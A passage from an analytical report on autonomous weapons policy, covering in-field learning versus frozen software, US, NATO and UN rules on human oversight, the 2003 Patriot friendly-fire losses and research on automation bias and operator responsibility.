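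An anti-personnel landmine can be reliable and predictable in the narrow sense, because it explodes whenever enough weight presses on it. But nobody who lays one knows whether a soldier or a child will step on it, or in which year. Similarly, a loitering weapon that attacks radars may detect the right signal every time, but its user does not know which radar it will strike or who will be standing nearby.

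Landmines weaken the case for freezing weapons once they are fielded. They never learn or change, yet their effects were so indiscriminate that states agreed to ban them in 1997. Freezing a weapon preserves whatever people know about how it works, but it does not help them predict what the weapon will encounter. For that, they need limits on its targets, area and time of use, which the ICRC also recommends.

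Learning in the field also makes a system less predictable in the narrow sense. According to the ICRC, most civilian applications stop training before they go into use because combining training and use leads to more errors and failures.

The ICRC wants binding rules. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the ICRC urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a threshold, since the ICRC itself says every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense. A weapon that learns in the field is an obvious candidate for the ban, but a frozen neural network that nobody can explain might qualify too. The ICRC's position is therefore stricter in some cases than a freeze on changes after fielding.

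Agreement on such a threshold seems a long way off. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the expert group's final text of September 2026 removed references to predictability and reliability.

### China's "evolution" criterion

China also treats uncontrolled learning as a mark of an unacceptable weapon. At a 2018 session of the expert group, it listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including a "self-evolutionary nature", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (9 August 2022) defines "evolution" as the ability to "learn autonomously, expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations". Lawfare quotes the earlier wording as "in a way exceeding human expectations", but the difference may come from translation.

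The other four characteristics are a sufficiently lethal payload, no human intervention or control during the entire task, no way to terminate the operation once it starts, and killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. The paper proposes a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The ban therefore would not cover a munition that teaches itself to attack new kinds of target if its operators can abort the operation or if it can tell a tank from a bus.

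The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako, calls China's proposed ban remarkably narrow and finds it unchanged through the 2025 sessions. The evolution criterion makes the ban narrower, because a weapon must meet every criterion to be covered. A weapon that killed everyone in its path and could not be stopped would fall outside the ban if its software did not change after fielding. Existing law already forbids a weapon that kills regardless of target, whether or not it learns.

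Chinese delegates interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not consider the definition narrow, because they thought technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight. They may be right about the technology, but such weapons would still have to meet the other criteria. China's paper sets a higher standard for "acceptable" weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. But it proposes that each country choose its own measures to regulate them, so it offers little support for an international rule against in-field learning.

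### Decay and faulty updates

Supporters of self-modification object that a frozen model goes out of date as the enemy adapts. The ICRC cites an experiment in which small stickers made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An enemy who finds a similar trick against a frozen classifier can use it on every copy until a new version arrives.

Supporters of a freeze can reply that an enemy can also mislead a weapon that learns. The ICRC mentions a chatbot that kept learning from the public after its release and soon expressed extremist views. Commanders can also discover how an unchanging weapon fails and plan around it. If it mistakes tractors for launchers in snow, they can ground it until the snow melts.

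This is a good answer for a weapon the brigade can do without, but not for a battery defending a town. It also depends on somebody noticing the decay, so approval should expire after a set time or when the weapon meets conditions it was not tested in. Otherwise, the software stays frozen while the knowledge behind its approval goes out of date.

Critics also point out that people can make unpredictable changes. When engineers retrain a neural network, they do not know exactly what it has learned, and having a person start the training does not make the result easier to explain. The error in the valley came from a classifier that technicians had loaded.

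The reply is that engineers can test an update before anybody uses it, while a weapon that learns in flight may use its new version at once. Every copy of an update also shares its faults, which makes a bad update more dangerous at first, since all twelve munitions may attack tractors. But one recorded failure is enough to warn every unit with that version, and each can go back to the previous one. With twelve separate learners, a fault in one reveals little about the others. The case for human-made updates therefore depends on testing, and an army that sends out retrained classifiers without it gains very little from banning in-field learning.

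### A radar filter that tunes itself

A rule against change must distinguish adjusting from learning. Some radar filters, for instance, tune themselves to background noise. Such a filter measures the average background echo from sources such as rain and waves, and reports an object only if its echo is, for example, five times as strong. In clear weather the background is 2 units, so the threshold is 10. In heavy rain the background rises to 6 and the threshold to 30. An aircraft with an echo of 20 therefore appears on the screen in clear weather but not in heavy rain.

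A radar that adjusts its detection threshold to the level of noise changes one of its own settings, and the change affects what it detects. If the rule forbids that kind of change, it would ban a useful and well-understood kind of radar. Yet the formula for the threshold stays the same, and reviewers can calculate the threshold for any level of noise before the radar leaves the factory.

One workable test of whether a system has learned or only adjusted is to return it to its earlier conditions and see whether it behaves as it did before. A filter that changes its threshold from 10 during rain and returns it to 10 afterward has only adjusted. A classifier that retrained itself on snow would still behave differently after the snow melted, so it has learned.

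A second filter might also keep a map of echoes collected over several weeks and ignore whatever appears in the same place every day. This helps remove echoes from hills and wind turbines, but an enemy could fly a drone slowly over the same ridge each morning until the radar ignored it. Two identical radars on different hills would also come to detect different things. The second filter therefore fails the test, although its program may be only a few lines longer than the first. Supporters of a freeze would have to clear the map each time the radar starts, have people approve each new map, or do without the map.

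The test identifies systems whose behaviour reviewers can work out without knowing their history, but a system that passes can still be unsafe. The X-15's self-adjusting controls would probably have passed, since their gain was meant to rise and fall with flight conditions. The GGE on LAWS draft is less strict. It says that a weapon should not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. That wording would allow both filters if the states concerned considered their effects small.

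A freeze is therefore easiest to defend as a ban on changes that nobody could review beforehand. Such a ban allows the simple filter and perhaps some of the narrow parameter ranges that supporters of bounded self-modification want, though the two camps still disagree about learned models.

### What the view takes away from oversight

Freezing a weapon's software does little to limit what its overseers can learn about it. After an accident, investigators can load the version that was in use and run the recorded images through it again, even if the munition has been destroyed. They may be unable to explain why a neural network misclassified a tractor as a launcher, but they can find out how often it makes that mistake.

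Under a strict freeze, people lose a way to correct the weapon during the fight. After the first strike in the valley, the operator knows that the classifier confuses tractors with launchers in snow. An engineer on the radio might suggest raising the certainty required for an attack from 80 to 95 per cent. The operator is not allowed to make even that change, although a person would be triggering it and it might work. She can still abort the attacks or send the munitions elsewhere, and a run-time monitor can stop the attacks if its limits and rules were part of the approved version.

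If the software of a battery that protects a town starts missing one kind of rocket, the crew must either keep using it or switch to manual control until a reviewed update arrives, however long that takes.

Reviewers can reduce the problem by approving several versions in advance, such as one for snow and one for desert, and letting the operator choose between them. She could then switch the munitions back to last month's classifier while they circle. But this helps only with conditions that somebody foresaw and tested. If no approved version can handle the fault, she can stop the munitions but cannot repair them until they are off the battlefield.

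## What states and armed forces have committed to

The United States regulates autonomous weapons mainly through an internal order, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The Pentagon's staff and forces must follow it, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval, and other countries cannot hold the United States to it.

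The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving key terms ambiguous when it revised the text. People can also exercise this judgement before launch. For example, a fire-and-forget missile counts as only semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the targets they chose.

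### Who may stop a weapon under Directive 3000.09

This directive is the source of the rule Robert Work cited, which requires a weapon to end its attack or ask an operator if it cannot finish in the intended time. The rule also applies to the area and the other limits that the commander and operator intended. Designers may therefore have the weapon stop itself or refer the decision to a person, but they may not build one that continues past those limits without asking.

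This duty covers only departures from the intended limits. A munition could still dive at a tractor inside the permitted area, unless someone had also set a limit that the snow or the tractor would breach.

The directive requires designers to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions, but it does not give operators a general power to abort. The Pentagon has a separate category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, for weapons that let a person step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Pentagon does not require every autonomous weapon to belong to this category, so an army could field a munition that nobody can recall, provided it stops itself at its limits.

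Pentagon rules create an incentive to include an override, but only in defensive weapons. Supervised weapons do not need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials if they protect bases, ships or vehicles from incoming attacks and fire only at objects, not people. Adding an override to a munition that searches for rocket launchers does not exempt it from that approval.

The Pentagon also writes in the directive that reducing the consequences of failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It accepts some risk of mistaken attacks so that the weapons can still engage targets. That is a defensible choice for a battery protecting a town, but the directive gives no figure for acceptable risk and leaves minimum standards to Pentagon officials.

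Much military software falls outside these rules. The directive does not apply to mines, cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, so a program that plans supply convoys could send trucks down a dangerous road without breaching it.

### Who may approve a change

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

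A modified weapon must go through both rounds again if the changes take it outside the earlier approval. These may be changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the countermeasures that the Pentagon expects from an enemy. Smaller changes still need testing. The table applies these rules to the munitions over the valley.

| Change | New approval by senior officials | Testing |
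|---|---|---|
| Technicians load a new classifier for the same mission | Only if the new algorithm falls outside the earlier approval | Yes, to check that critical safety features still work |
| The brigade sends the munitions after supply trucks instead of launchers | Yes, if the approval did not extend to such targets | Yes, before the new approval |
| Snow falls and the software stays the same | Only if the approval did not extend to such conditions | The armed service must watch for changes in the surroundings that call for more tests |
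| The classifier retrains itself in flight | No specific rule | Required on a literal reading, but impossible before the next attack |

The entry on snow addresses the risk that the approval of frozen software goes out of date. The directive requires officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings, incoming data and use. A brigade whose army took this requirement seriously would have retested the classifier at the first snowfall. However, the directive sets no deadline for noticing such a change, and snow can arrive after the munitions have taken off.

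The directive does not forbid weapons from learning in the field, but its retesting rules make such learning hard to approve. Although the rules do not mention machine learning, they apply to "any further changes to the system" after the first operational tests, which is broad enough to cover a change that the weapon makes to itself. Testers must look for new operating states (new conditions the software can be in), and the Pentagon's director of testing may order trials of each one. There is no time for this if a munition retrains its classifier between two dives. But the directive asks only for "appropriate" testing, so supporters of bounded self-modification could argue that testing a whole range of settings beforehand is enough.

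The Pentagon expects people to repair weapons after fielding. Tests must show that a weapon's software can be changed fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" that users discover later. For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that the algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed with new data. The directive does not specify whether "timely" means hours or months. Separate guidance on AI-assisted software development has been in force since 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

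The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch also objected to this waiver. It removes a check by people who have no stake in delivering the weapon quickly, but the testing rules and the duty to end an attack at the set limits still apply.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. It is not clear from public reports whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

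The memorandum requires AI systems for national security to be controllable and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Like the Pentagon's 2020 principles, it does not specify whether a person or the machine should trigger that action.

US agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no commercial entity can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to prevent anyone from cutting off the supply chain during a conflict. A supplier that can switch off its software remotely could do so during a battle, and so could an enemy who broke into the supplier's network.

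The rule can delay corrections. Suppose the company behind the brigade's classifier learns from another customer that it mistakes tractors for launchers in snow. The company can warn the brigade, but it can't disable the classifier or send out a repair until the government agrees. That is tolerable if an official answers within the hour. The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" covers both repair and recovery, but the memorandum sets no time limit for the government's decision.

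Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Many observers saw this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic, according to Nguyen and Horowitz at the Council on Foreign Relations. NDTV reported that Anthropic had insisted its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The company was trying to limit in advance how its product could be used. The memorandum leaves that judgement to the military chain of command and gives outside regulators no role.

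The memorandum binds federal agencies but gives nobody a right to sue. A later president can replace it, as Trump did with his predecessor's memorandum on the same subject.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive governs weapons, while joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new edition of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified but not public, so outsiders know it mainly from a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

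The chapter on the future of targeting refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The passages that Bloomberg quoted do not specify whether the person monitoring could cancel a strike or only watch it, so it is unclear whether people would stay on the loop.

A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, unless the official was excluding older automation from "AI". The first covers only "critical" decisions, which the official did not define.

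The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them, and it does not explain when a commander should override an AI-initiated action.

Some targeting experts hope that AI can also catch human errors. They suggest software that would compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person, who would review them and decide whether to stop the attack. The Pentagon was already investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Such a check would work only if the public map were right and the reviewer had time to look.

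### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these requirements into law. On 10 June 2026 it finished its draft of the annual defence policy act, which would turn the directive's review process into a statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require that autonomous weapons and military AI systems:

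- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include methods for intervening or ending an operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target selection data and logic.

These rules come closer than the directive to guaranteeing that a human can trigger corrective action, though they do not forbid automatic stops. Read literally, they would rule out a munition that nobody could reach after launch, even if it stopped itself at every limit. The same reading would also rule out many missiles that armed forces have used for decades, so the rules' effect depends heavily on which weapons the final wording covers.

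The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near-miss records would reveal some of the faults that automatic stops hide. Other brigades using the same classifier could then learn of aborted dives at tractors, if the data survived the crash.

The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons. It would also make the director of testing responsible for ensuring that they work as expected against an adaptive enemy. That work requires money, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

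The committee went further on nuclear weapons and would ban using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate one. The ban would leave the decision to start an attack to people, but it does not address who could stop a launch that had begun by mistake.

In July 2026 the rules were still a committee draft, which both chambers must approve and the president must sign before it becomes law. If the rules were enacted, a defense secretary could no longer drop them by reissuing a directive. The same draft calls for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. At the end of November, Pentagon officials setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command were still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass the legislation they wanted, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

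### NATO, the Political Declaration and Britain

America's allies have adopted similar but more general language. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of governability. Under this principle, allies should be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways, and should provide for appropriate interaction between people and machines. The principle does not specify who should take those steps. NATO expects members to test systems throughout their lives, but the strategy's principles are a political commitment and do not give NATO a veto over a member's software update.

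The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. In the final text, states undertake to ensure that self-learning or continuously updating systems have not lost critical safety features, for example by monitoring them. Endorsing governments can therefore field a weapon that learns in use without human approval for each change, but they have to watch the result.

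Monitoring critical safety features is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. After a munition's classifier has retrained itself, a monitor can confirm that the self-destruct timer still works, but confirming that the classifier still recognises a tractor is much harder unless somebody has designated that ability a critical safety feature and found a way to test it in flight.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's internal 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into instructions and makes named senior officers responsible for applying them. Staff must follow it, but like the American directive, it creates no obligation to other states.

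### The expert group's text

States are discussing an international instrument on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2023 they told their expert group on lethal autonomous weapons to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether it would be binding.

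The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 128 states agreed to the text, which was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, described the result a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements describe the weapons they cover, require human judgement and control, and set out how people exercise it. They also include measures on responsibility and on reducing risk at different stages of a weapon's life. Users must be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

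In den Bosch did not mention deactivation, operator intervention or changes to a weapon in use. His summary does not show whether the GGE on LAWS kept the clause in its December 2025 draft on weapons that modify their own mission parameters. That draft was not a commitment, because its opening lines made every provisional agreement depend on agreement on the whole.

Negotiators removed a good deal of text at the end, including the references to predictability and reliability. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

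A smaller dispute concerns whether the draft's safeguards would be legally binding. In March 2026, one part of the draft described its measures as "in addition to their legal obligations". *Box IV* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign against autonomous weapons, called for deleting the phrase so that the measures could themselves become law. With the phrase in place, a government could describe a shut-off mechanism as good practice and still leave it out.

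### Whether existing law is enough

Russia supported the expert group's report but opposes new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions. Russia believes such weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. The United States also opposed new binding rules, according to a Reuters report published by ThePrint in March 2026.

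Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which binds Russia but not the United States, requires a party to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. If a munition's classifier labels a tractor as a launcher and no person is observing the target, the mistake is not apparent to anyone, and the duty to stop never takes effect. An army could therefore comply with the rule and still buy weapons that leave no one able to notice such a mistake.

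Letting each state choose its own form of control would leave that gap open, since one army might require an abort button while another might accept a timer. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that a collection of national interpretations would weaken the law. Other supporters of new rules pointed to gaps in accountability, because the law of war places duties on states and people, not on machines.

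According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. Austria argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing.

The ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow the description of the weapons covered, because every later provision depends on it. In its working paper for the final session, it also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. Perfect compliance with the second rule would help farmers more than any shut-off switch, but a weapon whose classifier mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher would still break it. Limits on targets therefore cannot replace a means of correction.

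China and Britain welcomed the report and looked forward to a new mandate. China wanted the mandate to be mutually acceptable and reached by consensus. Britain wanted to preserve the agreement the group had achieved and to keep legal, military and technical experts involved.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews reported that the conference had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty.

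Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude such an instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

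That large majority cannot outvote an objector in Geneva, where the forum works by consensus. The best reason for staying there is that a text all the major military powers accept would cover the armies most likely to use these weapons. But consensus gives the states most reluctant to accept an obligation the most influence over its wording. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could require a human off switch on every autonomous weapon, but it would bind only the states that joined.

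The conference did not require an abort button for operators, automatic stops or human approval before a weapon's software changes. Until the group finishes its work, probably in late 2028, each armed force makes those choices itself, subject to the existing law of war.

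## Can operators intervene in time and with understanding?

An operator needs both time and understanding to trigger corrective action effectively. An operator who sees that a weapon is attacking the wrong object may still press the button two seconds too late, and one who has a full minute may miss the mistake because the screen doesn't show it.

### A time budget

Take an invented air-defence battery. A missile approaches at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. The radar detects it at 20 kilometres, and the battery must intercept it before it comes within 2 kilometres. The missile crosses the 18 kilometres in between in

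18,000 ÷ 680 ≈ 26 seconds

Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to notice the new symbol, 10 to work out what it represents and 5 to decide. That takes 20 of the 26 seconds available and leaves 6 for the interceptor. If two missiles arrive together and she handles them in turn, she needs 40 seconds. The radar would have to detect two missiles at about 29 kilometres, or three at about 43, just to give her time to decide.

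If the operator does not respond to the second missile and the battery needs her approval for each launch, it holds its fire and the missile gets through. If the battery instead fires unless she vetoes the launch, it shoots at an object that no one has looked at, which might be an airliner. Holding fire is therefore the better default when most approaching objects are friendly, and firing is better in a heavy missile attack.

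The same shortage of attention limits how many aircraft one person can control. *GURU* (2026), a preprint on automating engineering and operations, cites an American civil rule that bars one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. It also describes a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. The aircraft handled movement and coordination, while people remained responsible for goals, limits, authorisations and exceptions.

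That arrangement removes most of the work, but exceptions tend to come without warning and several at once. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013), an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the problem that automation needs human help if it handles unusual situations badly, but giving that help may overload the operator. Some of DARPA's trials also took place with communications offline, so no commander could have corrected anything at those times.

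### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew can still abort an interceptor in flight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries fought eleven engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and in the other two they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

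The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply and fired in self-defence.

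The battery crew's information was wrong for reasons they could not see. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Nobody had loaded the battery with the unencrypted IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

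Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led a study of the human causes of the two losses. The figures may count from different moments. The ministry's is probably the better guide to how long the crew could have waited, because the British inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

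The crew had a full minute, which makes the loss harder to blame on speed. The ministry concluded that if they had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had time to wait but saw no reason to, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

After this loss, commanders tried to give people a chance to check a target again before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made the launchers ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this arrangement failed in April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the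 first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile where the track had predicted one, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

The standby order had given humans control over firing, and the tactical director fired without knowing it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor after launch, reasoning that there was enough evidence of the mistake by then. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks both crews did what their training and their commanders had taught them.

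### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls behind the losses. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine ballistic missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

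With such a ratio, even a rare error can make many alarms false. If Patriot had mistaken only one in 5,000 friendly flights for a missile, it would have raised roughly eight false alarms over the campaign alongside the nine real ones. Nearly half its alarms would have been wrong, and a crew that knew this would hesitate over every one.

Patriot crews did not know that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. Operational tests had revealed the problem, but Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed it and that the warning was never included in operator training. Crews practised routine drills instead. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky.

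Hawley also doubts that better people would have solved the problem. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it hard to stay alert while nothing unusual happens, and they are slow to regain a grasp of the situation when something does. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still accepts automation, because a crew that insisted on approving every shot could not cope with a mass missile attack.

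The corrections after the losses show how hard it is to prevent mistaken firings while still stopping missiles in time. The Air Force first barred crews from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army rewrote the software, tried out a new coordination centre in battalion headquarters and taught trainees to question the system's classifications.

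The results were modest. When the Army tested the new software in 2006, Hawley and his colleagues saw crews make many of the same errors, including further simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. In 2017 he wrote that training was still not much longer and that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Identification also remains a problem. After friendly fire destroyed three F-15s in Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asked whether all three jets had failed to answer the IFF challenge or the crew or software at the receiving end had missed their replies. It left open whether a Kuwaiti jet or a Patriot battery had fired.

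### Experiments on approval, veto and automation bias

Two accidents cannot show how often operators fail, or whether requiring their approval works better than giving them a veto. Researchers have compared the two in simulators. In one experiment, each operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The experiment tested four levels of automated help, and at the highest level the system acted unless the operator objected. Operators with this veto did best on several measures, but their drones destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. An armed force that compared only average scores would choose the veto and get more of the worst errors.

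The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation, as the crew that fired on the Tornado did, makes an error of commission. An operator who does nothing because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are an especially serious risk when operators have a veto, because the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

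The best recent evidence on soldiers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US military academy, West Point, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025 and the public in 2022. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each, with some of the features hidden.

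In most rounds, participants first gave their own answer and then received advice, which might be right or wrong. The researchers randomly attributed the advice to an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
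| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Adviser an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Adviser a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The overall rates in the paper's summary statistics are higher, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the cadets' rate is still the lower of the two. The cadets changed their answers less often and gave weight to how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly did. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture would give the answer, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, perhaps partly because of their military education.

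That conclusion needs some caution, because the cadets were also much better at the task. In the untimed practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect skill at recognising aircraft rather than a sounder attitude to AI. This would still be useful to an army, since it suggests that operators should practise the judgement itself as well as learn about the software.

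Participants in the experiment also worked under easier conditions than a Patriot crew does. No lives depended on their answers, and they saw the aircraft and committed to an answer before the advice arrived, so they had something to compare it with. The crew that shot down the Tornado instead saw a symbol that the machine had already chosen.

More accurate machines will not necessarily make operators better at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more errors with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. When a machine is nearly always right, checking it seems pointless, and the operator is least prepared for it to be wrong.

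Operators can also err by overriding a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Giving operators the power to stop an attack would not have helped the passengers, because the crew wanted to fire. An automatic block on firing at anything the system classified as civilian might have saved them, though such a block would be dangerous if the enemy could imitate an airliner.

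### Measuring the operator's share

If an operator nearly always agrees with the machine, we can fairly ask how much she contributes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to measure that contribution. The measure depends on entropy, written *H*, which is the uncertainty about an outcome in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0.

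Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and *Z* the result, which is that the weapon attacks the object or leaves it alone. The operator's share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. Only the operator can account for the remaining uncertainty, so the ratio runs from 0, when the classification fully determines whether the weapon attacks, to 1, when the classification has no effect on the result.

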